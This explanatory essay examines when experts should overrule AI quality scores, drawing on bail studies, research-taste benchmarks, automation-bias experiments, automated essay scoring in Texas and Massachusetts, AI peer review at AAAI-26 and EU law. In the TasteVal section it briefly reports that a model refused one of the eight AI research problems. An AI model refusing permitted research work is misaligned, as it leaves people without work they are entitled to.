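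The experiments are now several years old. If the same pattern holds, human overrides would do more harm today where AI has improved more than people have, although combinations of people and AI may also have improved.

Other ways of combining judgements work better. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written medical cases. Groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems, because people and AI made different mistakes that partly cancelled out. The mixed groups pooled their answers, so no one person could discard the AI's contribution.

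The formula for adding up indicators shows why averaging a reviewer's judgement with a score helps. Suppose each has a correlation of 0.5 with a paper's quality, and their errors are unrelated, so that they correlate with each other at 0.25. Their average then has a correlation of 0.63 with quality. If the reviewer instead overrules the score whenever the two disagree, the correlation stays at 0.5. Averaging helps less if they make the same mistakes, and if they correlate with each other at 0.6, the average reaches only 0.56.

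### A model that chose experiments better than experts

Scientists often say that research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running, comes only from experience. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of it on eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. In each attempt, a person or a model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did all the programming. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing time on one powerful graphics processor and ended with a score on data that the person or model had not seen.

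The researchers recruited 24 experts with relevant experience, had at least two attempt each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. They measured efficiency by the computing time needed to reach the same result, so a model that needed ten hours where the expert needed 20 would be twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and an attempt cost about \$280 for the model and \$9,100 for an expert. The interval is wide because there were few problems, and the model refused one of them.

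The comparison was strict in one respect, since each model's average over several attempts had to beat the best human attempt. But the problems suited models well, because every experiment produced a quick and reliable measure of progress, which much research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid that measure on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. No experts tried the problems with the measure hidden, so the test doesn't show whether they would have coped better.

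The experts were also still better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result, so a person reviewing its work could help by asking for repeat runs.

TasteVal shows that experts' judgement in their own field isn't always better than a model's, even on matters that people often attribute to taste. It doesn't measure the choice of problems to work on or what happens when an expert overrules a model's plan.

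### Where there is no outcome to check

All these comparisons depend on an outcome that neither the expert nor the algorithm controls. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark has no such outcome. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked better. The right answer in each pair is the proposal that experienced researchers preferred, and other researchers agree with these answers about 77% of the time. If a model picks the other proposal because of something the researchers missed, its answer still counts as a mistake. A model can match the experts' preferences on TASTE more closely than another researcher would, but its score can't show that those preferences are wrong.

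In a discussion of *TASTE*, one of its developers similarly distinguishes research that is easy to verify from research that is hard to verify, and notes that benchmarks are easier to build for the first kind. Most of the evidence that models have good judgement will therefore come from areas where judgement can be checked against outcomes.

Who should have the last word depends on whether quality is measured by a later outcome or defined by expert judgement. If there is a later outcome, people can compare both the expert's judgement and the score with it, and an expert who is usually less accurate has no good claim to overrule the score on grounds of accuracy. If expert judgement defines the quality, the score is only a prediction of that judgement. For example, if a translation is meant to sound natural to native speakers, and native speakers who consider it carefully agree that it doesn't,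 a high score is wrong.

In an intermediate case, quality doesn't depend on what experts think, but their judgement is the only way to find out about it. Experts may all overlook the importance of a new idea, but disagreement from a score trained on their ratings isn't evidence that they have, because the score's authority comes from those ratings. The disagreement would have to come with a reason they can check, such as a specific error or a result they had not read.

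When quality means the shared opinion of qualified people, one expert's view is only an estimate of it, as the score is, so a single expert should not always prevail. For ACL Rolling Review, GPT-5.4's scores seemed to be about as good an estimate as one reviewer's rating, so replacing the score with one reviewer's view would gain little. The case for letting a panel overrule the score is much stronger.

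Dawes would object to giving experts more authority just because nobody can check them. Admissions committees, for example, care about success over a whole career, which no one can measure for decades. If people combine information badly when researchers can check the result, there is no obvious reason to think they combine it well in cases like this. This is a strong argument for using a formula to combine indicators when everyone agrees whether a higher value of each is better or worse. The argument is weaker for a learned score that may have picked up unwanted patterns, because only expert judgement can reveal them when there is no outcome to check the score against.

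### Merit, wine and other mixed cases

Many kinds of quality can be only partly checked against an outcome. Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, describe a formula that predicted the auction prices of mature Bordeaux wines better than expert tasters did, accounting for 83% of the variation. The tasters reacted angrily. Auctions are a clear test of price predictions, but a wine's price also reflects its reputation and rarity, so the formula didn't show that the tasters were wrong about which wines taste best.

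Scientific merit also combines qualities that can be tested with qualities that can't. Whether a proof is valid or the code reproduces the reported numbers doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion, so if a program checks these properly, its result should stand even if a reviewer disagrees. How much other researchers use a paper becomes clear after some years, so a citation model's predictions can be fairly compared with an editor's. There is no comparable test of whether the question was worth asking or how much weight originality should get relative to rigour.

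Bail decisions are unusually simple because the law in that city gave judges one aim, to release most people while limiting misconduct. Angelova and colleagues point out that sentencing and college admissions allow several aims, and an algorithm may predict only some of them. An override that worsens the predicted outcome isn't necessarily a mistake, since it may serve an aim the algorithm ignores. Accepting papers is more like sentencing than bail in this respect. An editor who passes over a paper with high predicted citations to publish a careful replication may be knowingly accepting fewer citations.

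Dawes describes a way to separate judgements about what matters from judgements about how well each option performs. In 1974 the police in Denver wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, and opponents said these caused worse injuries. Both sides argued about particular bullets. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, instead asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those aims, which were stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. With the aims weighted equally, the highest-rated bullet stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to cause injury, and the city adopted it. An editorial board divides the work in the same way when it sets its own weights for separately scored criteria.

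### Accuracy and accountability

An organisation may want a person to decide even if the score is more accurate, because someone who loses a job or a grant can ask a person for reasons, and that person can answer for a mistake. These are good reasons to let a person decide, but they don't make the decisions more accurate, and in the bail study human discretion led to measurably worse outcomes.

Making decision-makers more accountable doesn't necessarily make them better at deciding when to overrule a score. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but misconduct rates hardly changed. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon after the election.

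An algorithm can also change who gets blamed for a bad decision. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail cases in which judges received recommendations for some defendants but not others. Recommending leniency raised the number of lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that a judge who followed the recommendation risks less if the defendant reoffends. An editor could likewise reject a paper because its low score makes the decision easy to defend. A person would still formally make the decision, but authors would have little reason to think that person had judged their work.

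## Arranging the expert's final decision

Even when an organisation officially gives experts the final decision, the score can determine the outcome in practice. This can happen when experts have only a few minutes for each case, see the score before they have formed an opinion, or have to justify disagreeing with the score but not agreeing with it.

### How a score influences the person who sees it

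Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right about when to act. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without the aid.

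Expertise only partly protects against wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to standard categories of cancer risk. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made some of them wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
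|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experts can reasonably place some reliance on an aid that is usually right. But when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong category more than half the time, so an organisation can't assume that an expert who looks at a wrong score will correct it.

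A related effect, anchoring, pulls people's estimates towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. The sentences averaged about five months after a roll of 3 and about eight months after a roll of 9. People have more reason to move towards a quality score, because it is relevant to their decision.

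Over time, people may also stop distinguishing the score from the quality it stands for, which Choi, Hecht and Tayler named surrogation. In their experiments, managers treated a performance measure as if it were the strategy it was meant to track, even when raising the measure worked against the strategy. Tying pay to the measure made this worse, but it also happened without that incentive. An editor has started to do the same when they treat a score of 8 as a reason to accept a paper without asking what that score predicts.

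The same research found that managers were less likely to confuse a measure with the strategy it represented when their pay depended on several measures, and when they had helped to choose the strategy. Only taking part in discussions about the strategy did not seem to help. Bentley (2019) found that letting people explain their decisions in writing also reduced surrogation. These results are another reason for a journal to score criteria separately and let its editors set the weights. It could also label each score by what it predicts, such as "expected citations", instead of "quality".

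### Judging before seeing the score

The simplest protection against anchoring is to have experts record their judgement before they see the score. This also keeps the expert's judgement usable as a check. Suppose an expert's own opinion $E$ and the score $S$, both in standard deviations from their averages, have a correlation of $\rho$. If the expert sees the score and moves a fraction $w$ of the way towards it, the correlation between the score and the rating the expert records is

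$$\frac{w + (1-w)\rho}{\sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho}}.$$

GPT-5.4's average correlation with a reviewer's rating was $\rho = 0.25$. If reviewers moved their ratings a fifth of the way towards the score, the correlation would rise to 0.46, and if they moved them halfway, it would rise to 0.79. The organisation would see strong agreement and might conclude that the score had improved. Statistical corrections would also fail, because they need expert labels that the score did not influence.

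Reviewers who all consult the same model first may also lose the variety that makes a second reviewer useful. When Baumann and colleagues had AI reviewers assess 60 papers, the AI reviews of each paper had an average embedding similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for the human reviews.

An expert who judges first can still use the score afterwards. At ICLR 2025, an AI system commented on reviews that people had already written, and 27% of the reviewers who received comments updated their reviews. An organisation can also keep the expert's first rating and combine it with the score by a fixed rule, which can be more accurate than either alone. The main drawback of judging first is that it takes time, since the expert has to study every case properly. Experts may also dislike the procedure. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice,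 for example by deciding first. These designs reduced overreliance, but people gave the worst ratings to those that reduced it most.

When the expert does see the model's output, it can be a number, a list of reasons or both. An expert can check reasons, but can only decide whether to trust a number. However, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. The most useful reasons are therefore ones the expert can verify quickly, such as "the proof of Lemma 3 divides by a quantity that can be zero". A statement that the paper "lacks novelty" should count for little unless it names the earlier work.

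### Escalating cases and overruling the score

A journal could put these ideas together as follows:

1. Two reviewers rate the paper separately, without seeing the score.
2. The software then shows them the score and any specific errors the model says it found.
3. The reviewers may change their ratings, but the first ones stay on record.
4. If the score and the reviewers' average still differ by more than a set amount, a third expert reads the paper without seeing the score or the earlier ratings.
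5. An editor decides and writes down the reason.

A journal that can't assign two reviewers to every paper has to choose which papers get them. Good candidates are papers near the cutoff, papers unlike the ones the model learned from, papers the model scored with low confidence, and papers whose authors appeal the decision. The journal also needs to assign two reviewers to a random sample of the remaining papers.

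The score often estimates what experts as a group think at least as well as one expert does, so there is a good case for requiring a second person to agree before anyone overrules it on a matter of taste. But a single reviewer who finds a fatal error should be able to stop the acceptance, because the error is a specific fact that anyone can check afterwards.

The journal should record the kind of reason an editor gives for overriding the score, such as a fact the score didn't use, a mistake the model made about the paper, or a different view of which qualities matter. If outcomes later become known, the journal can then see which kinds of override helped. It should also ask for a reason when the editor follows the score, because a busy editor will tend to agree with the score if only disagreement requires paperwork.

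Experts may rarely overrule the score because they follow it blindly or because it is usually right. To find out which, the organisation can show reviewers some deliberately wrong scores, as Dratsch and colleagues did, and then correct those scores before any decision goes out. If reviewers correct only 10 of 40 wrong scores, their review is a weak safeguard regardless of the policy.

### How large an audit sample has to be

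An audit sample is a random selection of scored items that experts judge whatever their score. If a fraction $p$ of all items contain a serious error, the chance that none of $n$ randomly chosen items does is $(1-p)^n$. With $n = 300$ and $p = 1\%$, this is $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%. An organisation that finds no serious errors in 300 items can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. As a shortcut, the limit is about $3/n$. It rises if the experts do find errors:

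| Serious errors found in 300 items | The true rate is probably below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 3.5% |

The calculation assumes that the experts recognise every serious error. If they catch only 80%, the limit after finding none in 300 items is about 1.25%. The experts should not see the scores, for the reasons above. The organisation should define a serious error before the audit starts.

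An audit that finds no errors across all items is weak evidence about a small group of them. If 30 of the 300 papers came from small institutions, finding no errors in those 30 shows only that the error rate for such papers is below about 10%. To be as sure about this group as about papers overall, the journal would have to audit another 270 papers from small institutions. The same applies to rejected papers if the journal rejects few, or to accepted papers if it accepts few.

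### Why confident scores need checking too

Experts who check only the items with low scores will miss every item that the model overrates, including any that an author has written to exploit it. If they instead check only the items for which the model reports low confidence, they will miss the errors it makes with high confidence, and data from school essays in Texas suggest that such errors can be common.

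Texas uses an automated engine to score written answers on its STAAR tests. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.7 million answers in reading and language arts. The engine scored all of them, and people then scored about 28%, including a random sample of about 10%, answers with unusual features, and answers in the lowest tenth for confidence. The human scorers did not see the engine's score, and their score became the final one. On the Spanish versions of the tests, people score all answers, according to Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023).

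For short answers, the confidence measure worked quite well:

| Short answers | Engine and human agree exactly | Two humans agree exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 87.1% | 84.8% |
| Low confidence | 72.5% | 78.9% |

But excluding answers with unusual features, about 18% of the short answers outside the random sample had low confidence. If the share was similar within the sample, the engine's scores differed from people's on about 10% of the high-confidence answers. These made up about 60% of all disagreements, because far more answers had high confidence. Disagreement isn't the same as error, since two people also disagreed on 15% of answers. Still, a check limited to low-confidence answers would have missed most of the cases in which a person would have given a different score. The random sample makes it possible to estimate the number of these cases.

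### Appeals in Texas

The system saves a lot of labour. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. Schools and parents can ask for a person to rescore a test for \$50. The state waives the fee if the score rises, and rescoring cannot lower a score.

According to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), the Dallas school district submitted 5,420 tests for rescoring in 2025, and 35% of the scores rose. Statewide, scores had risen on about 28% of 21,600 tests by the end of July. At one Dallas high school, seven pupils went from failing their English test to passing it.

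These figures are weak evidence against the engine. Districts chose which tests to submit, and presumably chose ones whose scores looked too low. Ordinary disagreement between scorers would also raise many scores. In the random sample from 2024, the engine and the human scorers gave essays the same mark for ideas only about 54% of the time, though their averages were close. If the human mark was higher in half of the remaining cases, about 23% of randomly chosen essays would have gained marks for ideas on rescoring. In July 2025, a Texas court ruled against districts that had challenged automated scoring, holding that rescoring can show whether a person agrees with the engine but not which of them is right.

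The third-grade results are harder to explain this way. Scores rose on about 85% of the roughly 450 third-grade tests that Dallas submitted, and on nearly 40% they rose by at least four points on a ten-point scale. The state could investigate by having several people score a random sample of third-grade essays without seeing the earlier scores.

Appeals also help only those who make them. The school's principal doubted that many of its mostly low-income parents would risk \$50. Pupils there benefited because the district took the risk for them. A random audit covers pupils whose parents and schools never complain.

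### A fault that a teacher noticed in Massachusetts

In 2025 a technical fault gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays on the MCAS, the Massachusetts state tests. People were already rescoring 10% of the essays to check for discrepancies, but *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that the state learned of the problem after a teacher in Lowell noticed in July that pupils' scores didn't match their essays. One essay had received 0 out of 7, though a district official thought it deserved 6. The testing contractor then had the affected essays rescored.

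If the 10% was a random sample drawn from a pool that included the affected essays, it would have contained about 140 of them. That should have been enough to reveal the fault unless the state looked only at average agreement, since 140 essays are fewer than 0.2% of the 75,000 that people rescored. A rule that flags every gap of four or more points would have been much more likely to catch an essay like the one in Lowell. The news coverage doesn't explain why the human check missed the fault.

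With an error this rare, a random audit of 300 essays would have had a 43% chance of including an affected essay, and reaching a 95% chance would have taken about 1,600 essays. An error rate "below 1%" would have allowed up to 7,500 wrong scores. The teacher could find the fault because the state sends schools preliminary results and gives them time to report problems. People who know the work and can see the score are a useful addition to an audit, particularly for rare faults that affect a few people badly.

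### AI reviews without scores at AAAI-26

The AAAI-26 conference gave every paper that reached full review, 22,977 in all, one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The AI reviews contained no score or recommendation and replaced no human reviewer. Producing them took less than a day and cost under \$1 per paper.

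The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Senior committee members saw the AI review alongside the human ones when they decided which papers should advance to the second phase. Authors whose papers advanced could respond to the AI review.

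The organisers received 5,834 survey responses about individual reviews, 2,009 of them about AI reviews. Of the people who answered about AI reviews, 53.9% found them useful and 20.2% did not. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors. But they thought AI reviews overemphasised minor issues and contained more technical errors of their own. In written comments, the most common complaint was poor judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact.

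A test with planted errors gives similar evidence. Biswas and colleagues inserted 783 errors into papers from the previous year's conference. The system found 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of those in significance. The stage dedicated to significance had found 53%, so the final review left out some problems that the system had already detected.

Of the committee members who responded, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. This suggests that committee members still made the decisions themselves. The evidence is weak, though, because the survey was voluntary and people often don't notice when they have been influenced. There was also no comparison group to show whether the AI reviews changed or improved decisions, because every paper in full review received one. A future pilot could give AI reviews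 to a random half of the papers and have independent experts judge the decisions on both halves.

Baumann and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI reviews.

### Authors explaining their work at STOC 2027

STOC is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. Its committee has 99 members, who can also call on outside reviewers.

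STOC's 2027 rules let reviewers use language models, but the *Call for Papers* keeps people responsible for every review and decision. Submissions are public and name their authors, and nobody may author more than five. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the result and the ideas behind the proof. The *Author Video Instructions* allow AI help with the slides, but an author must give the talk and be visible in the recording.

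The video gives reviewers evidence of whether the author understands the work, which a score based on the paper can't provide. It is much weaker evidence of whether the theorem is correct or important. Without live questioning, an author who has practised an AI-written script might still give a good talk, while a nervous speaker who understands the work might give a poor one. This matters because reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits, though they may also ignore the video. If committee members divided the videos among themselves, each would spend roughly six to eight hours watching. STOC describes its new rules as experiments, and authors won't receive decisions until February 2027.

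STOC 2026 used AI more cautiously. Authors could ask for an AI review that checked their mathematics, which let them fix mistakes before anyone judged the paper. The conference did not pass these reviews to the committee, so the AI's opinion could not anchor a reviewer.

### What European law requires

European Union law limits some decisions based on scores. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Guidelines from European data protection authorities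 add that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, so the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scored people's ability to repay loans. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Under the ruling, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 merely by buying the score from another company and having its own staff sign the decision. In February 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how such a decision used their data, and that a complex formula alone is not enough.

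These rules could apply to a score that determines who gets a job or a university place. It is less clear whether rejecting a single paper affects its author significantly enough for them to apply.

The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists these, including systems that evaluate what students have learned, select job applicants, or help decide on promotions. A system that scored researchers for promotion at a university would probably be covered, but the annex doesn't mention peer review of papers. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

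Neither article applies to these systems yet. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules, and Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date it entered into force. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, the main dates are:

| Rules | Date they apply |
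|---|---|
| Most of the AI Act | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in Annex III, such as essay scoring and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2028 |

The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards planned for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. Until December 2027, Articles 14 and 26 do not require an EU school or employer that uses such a score to arrange human oversight. But Article 22 of the GDPR already applies if the score effectively makes the decision.
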